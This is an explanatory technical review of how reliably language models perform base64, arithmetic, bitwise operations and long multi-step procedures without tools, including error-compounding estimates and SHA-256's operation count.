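*Base64Bench*, a benchmark that a researcher posted on a forum in October 2025, grew out of a chance observation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was writing a fictional transcript of an AI agent at work and included the output of a program that encodes credentials in base64. No program had run, so Gemini had made up the output itself, but most of it decoded correctly. The identifier and timestamp were right, and another field had a hyphen in place of an underscore. Most of the errors were in a long random key and made it unusable.

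The benchmark contains 1,700 texts of 34 types, including common words, error messages, web addresses and imitation passwords. Models had to encode each text in base64 and, separately, decode it, without tools or a chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the items exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 got 65.8% on its minimal reasoning setting. These were not necessarily the best models available. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 have no scores because they either refused the task or triggered Anthropic's output filters too often.

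Many of the failures were nearly correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises to 91.6% if the threshold is 0.95 edit similarity instead of an exact match. This may still understate how close its encodings were, because the scoring program decodes a model's base64 before comparing it with the original. An answer it can't decode scores zero, even if only one character is missing.

Almost all the models could encode common words and technical phrases, and the larger ones could also convert random strings of moderate length. For random strings of about 130 characters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% perfectly and decoded 58%. The test used only 50 strings of each type, so the difference between 21 and 29 successes could be due to chance.

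Accuracy fell sharply for longer strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly encoded only one random string of about 800 characters, and no model correctly encoded any of the imitation private keys, which are about 1,700 characters long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly decoded one of those keys, and it was the only model to correctly decode any random string of 800 characters or more.

Most models decoded better than they encoded, as GPT-4 did with shift ciphers. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were much better at decoding. But Claude Sonnet 4, the best encoder in the test, encoded better than it decoded, and so did Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi K2.

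### Short phrases in base64 and hexadecimal in 2026

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a simple decoding check as a control for other experiments. They gave three models texts containing a correctly encoded phrase and told the models which encoding to look for.

| Model | Base64 phrases recovered | Hexadecimal phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 of 87 | 53 of 56 |
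| GPT-5.4 mini | 87 of 87 | 55 of 56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 of 87 | 55 of 56 |

Hexadecimal writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and a–f, so "Cat" becomes "43 61 74". It is simpler than base64 because a letter's code never depends on its neighbours. A model could decode it using a table with one entry per character, and the same method would work for the Atbash cipher or text written in binary. Models scored no better on hexadecimal than on base64, but they made so few errors that the difference means little.

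These are the best results so far, on an easy version of the task. The phrases were in English and had at most four words and 20 characters. The scoring ignored spaces, punctuation and capitalisation, so a decoding could count as correct without matching every byte. All three models could reason before answering, which the models in *Base64Bench* could not, so the two sets of results don't show a trend. Even 87 successes out of 87 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

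### Memorised text or converted bits?

A model could score well on base64 either by remembering how common words and phrases look when encoded or by having learned a general way to convert any text.

Hartmann expects training to favour learning the general rule for base64 over memorising examples. The web contains a lot of base64, often next to the text it encodes, and a model in training has to predict both. Memorising every example would take far more capacity than learning the rule. This is a good reason to think a model could learn base64, but we can't infer from it how large the model has to be or how accurately it will apply the rule. Hartmann describes the result as perfect reconstruction, which the later scores contradict.

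Random strings are the best available test of whether a model has a general method or has memorised examples, because it can't have memorised the encoded form of a string that nobody has written before. GPT-4's 92% in 2024 can't distinguish between these explanations if its test words were all as common as "environment", and neither can the 2026 controls, which used English phrases. In *Base64Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly encoded 21 of 50 strings of 130 random characters, each of which requires getting about 44 groups right in a row. It must have had some method that works on unfamiliar text. Llama 3.1 8B encoded some common words but none of the more random strings, as one would expect from a model that had mostly memorised examples. The explanation therefore probably differs from model to model.

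A low score on random strings wouldn't prove memorisation if models were bad at handling random strings in general. *StringLLM* (2024), a benchmark of general text-processing tasks, found some evidence that they are, as eight of ten models did worst on random strings when given plain instructions. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests letter-level tasks and pairs each English word with a random string of the same length, points the other way. Only 25 of its 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Neither benchmark tested base64, but matching lengths would improve a base64 test too, since the hardest random strings in *Base64Bench* were also the longest.

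Models also seem to use remembered chunks when they can. In a comment on *Base64Bench*, a reader described giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a damaged base64 text. The text seems to have lost one character just after its opening symbol, which would make an ordinary decoder produce gibberish from that point on. Claude still recovered most of the message, presumably by recognising familiar groups of characters instead of dividing the text into fours from the beginning. It also misread a garbled form of "Ctenidae", a family of spiders, as "candidate". This is only one example, but it suggests why a model may read damaged English better than a conventional program does and still fail on a password, which has no familiar chunks to recognise.

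Success on random strings doesn't show that a model manipulates bits. Base64 encodes each group of three letters as four characters. The first character depends only on the first letter, the second on the first two letters, the third on the last two, and the fourth only on the last. A model could therefore encode any text made up of letters and digits reliably, without splitting a byte, by memorizing 62 + 62² + 62² + 62 = 7,812 associations, which is not many for a large model.

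To tell whether a model converts bits or relies on associations between letters, a test would have to use bytes that rarely occur in readable text. An evaluator could write them in hexadecimal and ask for base64. For example, 8f 03 d1 becomes "jwPR". A model that converts bits should encode these bytes about as accurately as the text "Cat", apart from errors in the extra step of reading the hexadecimal, while one that relies on letter associations should do much worse.

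## How do errors grow as a procedure gets longer?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base64 scores fell sharply as the random strings got longer. A small chance of error at every step is enough to produce a drop like that. The simplest estimate assumes that all steps are equally reliable and independent. Real errors can be more common than this estimate predicts, because one mistake can lead to others, or less common, because a language model that checks its work can correct some.

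### The compounding formula

Call the probability that a model carries out one step correctly its step reliability, p. If errors at different steps are independent and the model never corrects a mistake, it gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability

P(all n steps correct) = pⁿ

Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model fails as often as it succeeds:

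n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Step reliability | Steps until success falls to 50% | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |

If errors are independent and rare, the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete ten times as many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that single-step tests understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks trivial on such a test.

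The formula can also convert whole-word accuracy into an estimate of per-letter accuracy. GPT-4 got 32% of seven-letter words right when it decoded shift ciphers letter by letter. The seventh root of 0.32 is about 0.85, so a model that got each letter right 85% of the time would get the same score. At that rate, it would decode a 100-letter message correctly less than once in 10 million attempts.

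That last number shouldn't be taken literally, because the 32% is an average over easy and hard shifts, and the formula magnifies the differences between them. Suppose GPT-4 had scored 64% on half of the words and zero on the rest. The average would be the same, but its letter reliability on the easier half would be about 94%, and its overall chance of getting a 100-letter message right would be about 1 in 1,200.

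Claude's base64 scores fit a constant error rate per group reasonably well. Claude correctly encoded 42% of 130-character strings, which contain about 44 groups of three characters. This corresponds to 98% reliability per group and predicts a success rate of about 0.5% on 800-character strings, which contain 267 groups. Claude correctly encoded one of 50 such strings (2%), slightly better than predicted, but one success is too few to draw further conclusions.

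### Easy steps that become hard together

Sinha and colleagues designed a task made up of simple steps. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's value, add it to a running total and reply with the new total, without writing out intermediate steps. Because the prompt supplied the facts and the method, mistakes had to come from carrying out the method.

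Among the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% reliability per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately to find the source of the errors. The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number in a dictionary. So the models could do each operation, but they struggled to keep a changing value correct while doing another operation.

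Models can sometimes keep a value reliably over many steps, though. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in sequence with its reasoning mode off. Each reply had to include the number of records so far, and the model made no counting errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. It was less reliable at recognising codes it had already seen. The rate of first mistakes on that task rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second, partly because the later repeats came after longer gaps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count also went wrong in all 20 runs.

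Step reliability also depends on how the prompt lays out the rules. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models a table of rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk" and asked them to follow a series of actions. When the table had 80 rules split into 40 states with two actions each, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still on the correct path after 50 steps in every run. When the 80 rules were split into two states with 40 actions each, it was still on the correct path in about 50% of runs. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble picking the right rule out of 40 very similar ones. Substitution ciphers may cause the same trouble, since their tables have 26 near-identical entries.

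### Long procedures in 2026

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 15 open models, most of them reasoning models. Each problem was a list of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps, and each step combined two earlier results. Averaged over the models, the first answer was correct 63% of the time with 5 steps and 20% with 95.

The compounding formula fits these averages badly. A score of 63% on 5 steps corresponds to a step reliability of 91%, which would leave about 0.02% of answers correct at 95 steps, but the actual average was 20%. The likely explanation is that the averages combine different problems and models. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, so the easier problems would have kept the average up as models failed the harder ones. Some long problems were also easier than their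 length suggests, because Panda and colleagues scored answers to three decimal places, and repeatedly multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 usually gives a result that rounds to 0.000.

Many failures were missing answers or skipped steps rather than arithmetic errors. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest problems, so missing answers could account for more than half of the overall decline. One 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote the correct number of steps 57 percentage points less often on 95-step problems than on 5-step ones. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly used fewer tokens on Tower of Hanoi puzzles as they became too large for it to solve. The paper's explanation is that the model gives up on attempts it expects to fail, but token counts alone can't establish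 that.

Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer. When Panda and colleagues accepted any correct answer in the output instead of only the first, the average score rose by 0.03 percentage points. We can infer little from this about corrections made during the working, because a model that fixed a mistake before answering would have counted as right the first time.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

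If a running total is wrong, every later total is wrong too, even if the model adds perfectly from then on. Serval tested this by adding 10 to the count in one of Qwen3-8B's replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and had not recovered 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

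*Debugging code world models* (2026) found the same kind of damage in a model that predicts how a program's variables change as it runs. The model had to follow a series of swaps. When it was given the correct swaps, it reached the right final arrangement 90% of the time after 128 steps. When it had to write the swaps itself, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. It usually failed because it wrote an incorrect swap, whose effects it then tracked correctly.

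A mistake can also make new mistakes more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen proportion were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a reply as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models did worse when more of their earlier replies contained errors. This was true even of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier replies were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model that tends to continue text in the most likely way will follow errors with more errors.

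This is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the history themselves. Samiei and colleagues saw the accuracy of smaller Qwen models fall in the same way over a run, but they did not change the history, so the growing length of the text could also be the cause.

GPT-4o may have the same problem with shift ciphers. Its accuracy fell over the first three letters of a phrase. If its errors were independent, it would have been equally accurate at every position, because one wrong letter doesn't change what the next letter should be. An early mistake may have made later ones more likely, but a skipped letter would also lower accuracy at later positions by moving everything after it one place along.

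### Why some long runs beat the formula

Errors can also bunch together, which leaves more runs free of them. In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) measured both single steps and complete runs, so the results can be compared with the formula. Podstawski fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B separately for each of six algorithms on networks of 20 to 30 points. A run took about 25 steps. At each step the model chose an action, and an outside program applied it and wrote out the new state. Without fine-tuning, the models completed none of 1,800 runs correctly.

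The formula's predictions below use the average length of a run.

| Algorithm | Model | Steps correct | Runs correct, by the formula | Runs correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search (visit the nearest points first) | Llama | 99.9% | 97% | 97% |
| Breadth-first search | Qwen | 97.0% | 46% | 95% |
| Colouring (give neighbours different colours) | Llama | 98.8% | 73% | 80% |
| Prim (connect all points at the lowest cost) | Llama | 93.9% | 21% | 41% |
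| Borůvka (the same goal by another method) | Llama | 92.7% | 16% | 21% |
| Dijkstra (find the shortest routes) | Llama | 83.5% | 1% | 13% |

The formula captures the main pattern, which is that a model that gets 93% of steps right will usually fail a 25-step procedure. But the measured figures are never lower than the predictions, and Qwen's result on breadth-first search is more than twice the predicted figure. Qwen made about 115 wrong choices over 150 networks but failed on only seven networks, so most of its errors must have fallen in a few difficult ones. Podstawski warns that a gap between step scores and run scores isn't proof that errors cause further errors, since some gap would appear even if errors were independent. These scores also allow for some recovery from errors, because a run counted as correct if its final answer was right.

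Self-checking could raise success much further. If a model gets 99% of steps right and then fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes without introducing new ones, its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%. The length of procedure it can finish without an error about half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693.

Models can also make mistakes when checking their work. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can take into account) sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. A check works best when it is much easier than the original step. For example, a model can detect that a result is too large without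 redoing the sum.

### Longer reasoning

Without tools, the most effective way to reduce these errors is to have the model write out more of its working. Samiei and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when a model had to apply two rules in one turn and give only the result. Letting the model write down the state after the first rule recovered much of the loss. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four dictionary values when it answered immediately, whereas its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, could add more than 100 values.

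They then gave several commercial reasoning models lists of words and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The table also shows the reliability per step that, if it stayed constant, would produce an 80% score at that length.

| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Equivalent step reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
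| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the per-step reliabilities implied by those lengths differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a test of single additions would hardly distinguish the two models. The exact lengths are uncertain because Sinha and colleagues tested each of the leading models on only 20 to 50 lists. Models released since then may handle longer lists.

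Addition is also forgiving, because a model can add numbers in any order and in convenient groups. To test a more strictly sequential task, Sinha and colleagues had models multiply chains of two-by-two matrices. Without written working, even the largest models failed to multiply just two. Reasoning again improved results greatly, so its benefit isn't limited to lists that a model can rearrange.

Reasoning also seems to stop old mistakes from causing new ones. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, which may be why. Or reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to imitate the text in their context. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not protect Gemma 3 models in the same way.

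### Splitting the work and voting

A system that showed the model only one step at a time achieved a far longer error-free run. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested it on Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier models working alone had rarely managed more than five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

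Their system prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The system repeated each prompt until one move had three more votes than any other, then accepted that move. It completed the puzzle without an error.

If each answer is correct with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability that the correct answer gets k votes ahead first is

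P(correct answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million steps, which would give a 34% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. Raising p to 99.9% would raise that chance to 99.9%.

The same method would help in the cipher example. If a model decodes each letter correctly 85% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three raises the accuracy per letter to 99.5%. The chance of getting 100 letters right rises from less than one in 10 million to 58%. Requiring a lead of five raises that chance to 98% and takes an average of about seven answers per letter.

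These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 mini's errors were independent by running it twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. They also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Longer reasoning can still be beneficial, but a single Hanoi move needs little working, so a very long answer usually means the model has become confused.

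Voting fails when a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. If only 40% of its answers are right, voting until one answer leads by three picks the correct one 23% of the time, and more votes make it worse. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but a few went wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs when given one move at a time, and in 76% with voting. With 12 pieces and 168 moves, the figures were 0% and 16%, although the same approach had completed a million moves of another puzzle.

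Pushkin and Abbé got better results by giving the model back some context. When several answers disagreed, their system had the model write eight consecutive moves, starting from the current position and the one before it, and voted on the disputed move. A wrong move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, giving the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so voting between models might help where repeated answers from one model do not.

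In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, a majority vote over many answers from Gemma 3 12B was only slightly more accurate than a single answer, even though the answers together used as many tokens as a chain of thought. The model could rarely carry out two steps without writing them out, so most of the votes were wrong.

### Which methods are unaided?

Splitting a task into separate requests requires an outside program to store the current state, send each request and combine the results. Voting also requires a program to collect and count the answers. Meyerson's million-step run and the improved Checkers Jumping results therefore don't count as unaided execution, even though the model chose every move. A program that can split a message into letters, count votes and join the winning answers could also apply a shift cipher itself, without errors. Sinha and colleagues also slowed the build-up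 of errors by deleting older turns from the conversation, which requires outside software too.

Following a long procedure can be hard for a model even when tools do the arithmetic. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, an older hash function, through 196 dependent tool calls. The model had to call the tools in the right order and copy four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, it produced the correct hash in 21 of the 34 runs that finished. Another 71 runs never produced a hash, though some of these were development runs that Pai and Xian stopped early.

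A harder version of the experiment replaced the tools with more copies of the model and took a majority vote of three for each calculation. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors, but the main copy still lost track of the numbers or skipped steps. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47. Runs usually failed within the first 24 calls unless the model's earlier reasoning was kept in the conversation.

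A model can imitate some of these methods within a single chain of thought by putting one letter on each line, copying out the current state after every step, or repeating a calculation and comparing the results. This is still unaided, but it protects less against errors than separate requests do. The first attempt is in the model's context when it writes the second, so the two are less likely to be independent, and the model may copy the same mistake.

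## Can models do exact arithmetic on bits and long numbers, and so compute a hash?

Computing one SHA-256 hash takes nearly a thousand operations on 32-bit numbers, and a single mistake makes the result wrong. A model would therefore need to get each operation right about 99.93% of the time to have an even chance of computing one hash correctly. Leading models of 2025 added short numbers well but made more mistakes as the numbers got longer. There seems to be no systematic test of whether a prompted model can compute a full cryptographic hash without tools.

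### Long addition

Adding two long numbers requires only a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. If the digits in a column add up to 10 or more, a 1 moves into the next column to the left. People therefore add from right to left, but a language model that answers immediately has to write the leftmost digit first, even though that digit can depend on the rightmost ones. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000.

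In a 2023 study by Yuan and colleagues, summarised in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), models' accuracy fell quickly as numbers got longer and carries accumulated. Models had less trouble following instructions. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 could carry out textbook algorithms on small inputs when the prompt spelled out every step, as long as the algorithms didn't involve heavy numerical work.

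*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits. Some often wrote answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution made a few errors, because it either didn't run code or miscopied the result.

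Two kinds of mistake account for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 88% of Claude's and 63% of GPT-5's. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits from different columns. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 10. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

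The way numbers are split into tokens probably contributes to misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to read digits in threes, typically misaligned numbers by three places, whereas the Gemini models, which seem to read single digits, usually misaligned them by one place. Bie and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse in which GPT-4 added more accurately when separators grouped the digits from the right. The models that seem to read single digits still made more misalignment errors overall.

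Errors on close carries look more like random slips. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and counted how many of those carries a model got right before its first mistake. The counts roughly matched those expected if the model had the same independent chance of failing at each close carry.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 long additions without tools. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length, then fell more sharply than independent errors would predict. Both findings could be correct, because Bie and colleagues looked at errors within sums of equal difficulty, while Hou and colleagues compared sums of different lengths. If each carry is more likely to go wrong in longer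 numbers, accuracy will drop faster than the compounding formula predicts, even if errors within a sum are independent. Hou and colleagues also put ten sums in each prompt, so longer numbers meant much longer replies.

The numbers in SHA-256 have at most ten decimal digits, so failures at 50 or 100 digits are weak evidence about hashing. The relevant measure is the small error rate on short sums, which these experiments were too small to measure. A model that gets 100 out of 100 sums right could still have a true error rate of 3%.

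### Multiplication

Unlike SHA-256, arithmetic coding uses multiplication, which shows more clearly than addition does how much models depend on writing out their steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models were excellent at addition with or without reasoning, but very poor at multiplication and division unless they could reason at length, which took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

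Small models often fail to multiply even short numbers when they answer immediately. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open models on 16,991 multiplications. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right when both numbers had two digits, 2.6% when both had three, and 0.8% when one had three and the other four. Problems without carries were easier. Qwen3.5-2B did better, with 56% correct overall, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, but even a small error makes an answer unusable in a procedure that requires exact numbers.

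The wrong digits also followed a pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. In the highest columns, most of its errors were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents a digit's parity more robustly than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested.

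Larger models seem to rely less on remembered products. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures how far models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters can multiply before making any error. Small models did best on problems that are common in text. Larger models more often got the last digit right and missed the answer by a multiple of 10, up to 100, as a person might in long multiplication. Carries also reduced their accuracy more than that of small models, which makes sense if the larger models were calculating the answer instead of recalling it.

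Tests of everyday arithmetic can make models look more dependable than this. In Rahman and Mishra's *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), o1, o1-mini and three other models each scored at least 86% on 25 basic problems. But Rahman and Mishra had already excluded three models that scored below 80% on a preliminary test, and they accepted decimals with only the first two places correct. They also didn't forbid coding tools in that part of the study, so the models may not have done the arithmetic unaided.

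### Operations on bits

Hash functions also work on individual bits. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, so misreading one bit always changes the parity. Addition modulo 2³² is ordinary addition that keeps only the last 32 bits. In hexadecimal, 6a09e667 + bb67ae85 is 1257194ec, and dropping the leading 1 leaves 257194ec.

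None of the studies above tests these operations on 32-bit numbers. The base64 results are only indirect evidence about binary conversion, since a model can encode text by remembering which letters produce which characters.

The closest evidence on XOR comes from an experiment in which Hou and colleagues had models multiply Pauli strings, which are rows of the symbols I, X, Y and Z used in quantum physics. The model combines two strings position by position and also tracks an overall factor, the phase. Without the phase, this is the same as XOR on pairs of bits, with I as 00, X as 01, Z as 10 and Y as 11. For example, X times Y gives Z, just as 01 XOR 11 gives 10.

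When Hou and colleagues ignored the phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the products right at a length of about 94 symbols, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at about 39. When the phase also had to be right, the length for Pro fell to about 80. A 32-bit XOR corresponds to only 16 symbols, so both models should get most XORs of that size right. But computing a hash requires getting hundreds of such operations right in a row, and the experiment doesn't measure reliability precisely enough to show whether either model could do that.

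Unfamiliar notation makes arithmetic harder even for reasoning models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models additions and multiplications with numbers of up to ten digits, in base 10 and base 7, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. On average, 40% of the base-7 multiplications remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model failed every attempt on 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications and 74% of four-digit ones.

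These results show what the models can sometimes do, but don't measure how reliably they do it. On three-digit base-7 additions, the smallest DeepSeek model was right on the first attempt 8% of the time, but solved 98% of the problems within 32 attempts. Hexadecimal and binary are far more common in training text than base 7, so models may lose less accuracy when using them.

Notation also affects how many close carries a sum contains. Under a generalised version of Bie and colleagues' definition, a column is a close carry if its total is exactly enough to carry or one less than that. The expected counts for random 32-bit numbers are as follows.

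| Notation | Digits | Share of columns that are close carries | Close carries per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 32 | 75% | 24 |
| Decimal | 10 | 19% | About 2 |
| Hexadecimal | 8 | 12% | About 1 |

By this measure, a model should do its additions in hexadecimal. That is awkward in SHA-256, which keeps switching between additions and operations on individual bits.

### SHA-256 on one block

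SHA-256 processes a message in blocks of 512 bits. *Mastering AI* (2024) explains that the program first pads the message with a single 1 bit, then zeros, then the message's original length as a 64-bit number. One block can therefore hold a message of up to 55 bytes, which is enough for most passwords.

The padded block consists of sixteen 32-bit words, W₀ to W₁₅. The message schedule expands them to 64. Selvakumar and Ratastogi (2014), in *Study the function of building blocks in SHA Family*, give the formula for each new word, with all additions modulo 2³²:

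Wᵢ = σ₁(Wᵢ₋₂) + Wᵢ₋₇ + σ₀(Wᵢ₋₁₅) + Wᵢ₋₁₆

The function σ₀ takes three copies of a word and rotates one right by 7 places and another by 18, so bits that fall off the right end reappear on the left. It shifts the third copy right by 3 places and fills the gap with zeros. It then XORs the three copies, so each bit of the result is the parity of up to three bits of the original. σ₁ does the same with rotations of 17 and 19 and a shift of 10.

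The main computation uses eight 32-bit registers, A to H, whose fixed starting values appear in *System Password Security* (2025). Each of the 64 rounds calculates two temporary values from the registers, one word of the schedule and a published constant Kᵢ:

T₁ = H + Σ₁(E) + Ch(E, F, G) + Kᵢ + Wᵢ

T₂ = Σ₀(A) + Maj(A, B, C)

Σ₀ and Σ₁ each combine three rotated copies of a word with XOR. Ch takes each bit from F where E has a 1, and from G where E has a 0. Maj takes the majority value among the bits of A, B and C at each position. The new A is T₁ + T₂ and the new E is D + T₁. The other six registers each take the previous value of the register before them, so B takes A's previous value.

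After the last round, the program adds each register to its starting value and joins the eight results to form the 256-bit hash. The total work for one block is:

| Stage | 32-bit additions | Logical functions |
|---|---|---|
| Message schedule | 48 × 3 = 144 | 48 × 2 = 96 |
| Rounds | 64 × 7 = 448 | 64 × 4 = 256 |
| Final additions | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 352 |

That makes 952 operations. Some are trivial for short messages, because most of the first sixteen words are zero. The rotations and shifts are harder than they look in hexadecimal. None of those in SHA-256 is by a multiple of four places, so they don't simply move whole hexadecimal digits. A model that does its additions in hexadecimal therefore has to break the digits into bits and regroup them hundreds of times.

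### How reliable each operation would have to be

If every operation counts as one step and errors are independent, the compounding formula gives the chance of a correct hash:

| Reliability per operation | Chance of a correct hash |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.007% |
| 99.9% | 39% |
| 99.93% | About 50% |

The estimated chance of a correct hash depends on what counts as a step. Ch, Maj and the σ and Σ functions each combine four or five simpler operations, such as rotations and XORs. Counting those separately gives 2,296 steps, and a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would produce a correct hash only 10% of the time. A model that worked bit by bit would write more than 30,000 result bits, and would need about 99.998% accuracy on each bit for an even chance of a correct hash.

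These counts leave out copying. The model has to carry six register values unchanged from each round to the next and find the right earlier words for each addition. It also has to recall the 64 constants exactly, unless the prompt supplies them.

Models can be about this reliable on easier steps. If GPT-5 were as reliable on each SHA-256 operation as it was on each addition in the word-list test by Sinha and colleagues, it would get about 91% of one-block hashes right. The same calculation gives about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both figures are probably too high for these models, since looking up and adding a two-digit value is much easier than adding two 32-bit numbers or XORing three rotated copies of one. A model that checked its work well could do better.

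### Why a nearly correct hash is worthless

A good hash function has the avalanche property, meaning that the smallest change to the input changes about half of the output bits. Rosetta Code's *MD5/Implementation* gives the MD5 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" with and without a full stop:

- Without: 9e107d9d372bb6826bd81d3542a419d6
- With: e4d909c290d0fb1ca068ffaddf22cbd0

Only two of the 32 digits match, exactly as many as one would expect between two random strings of that length.

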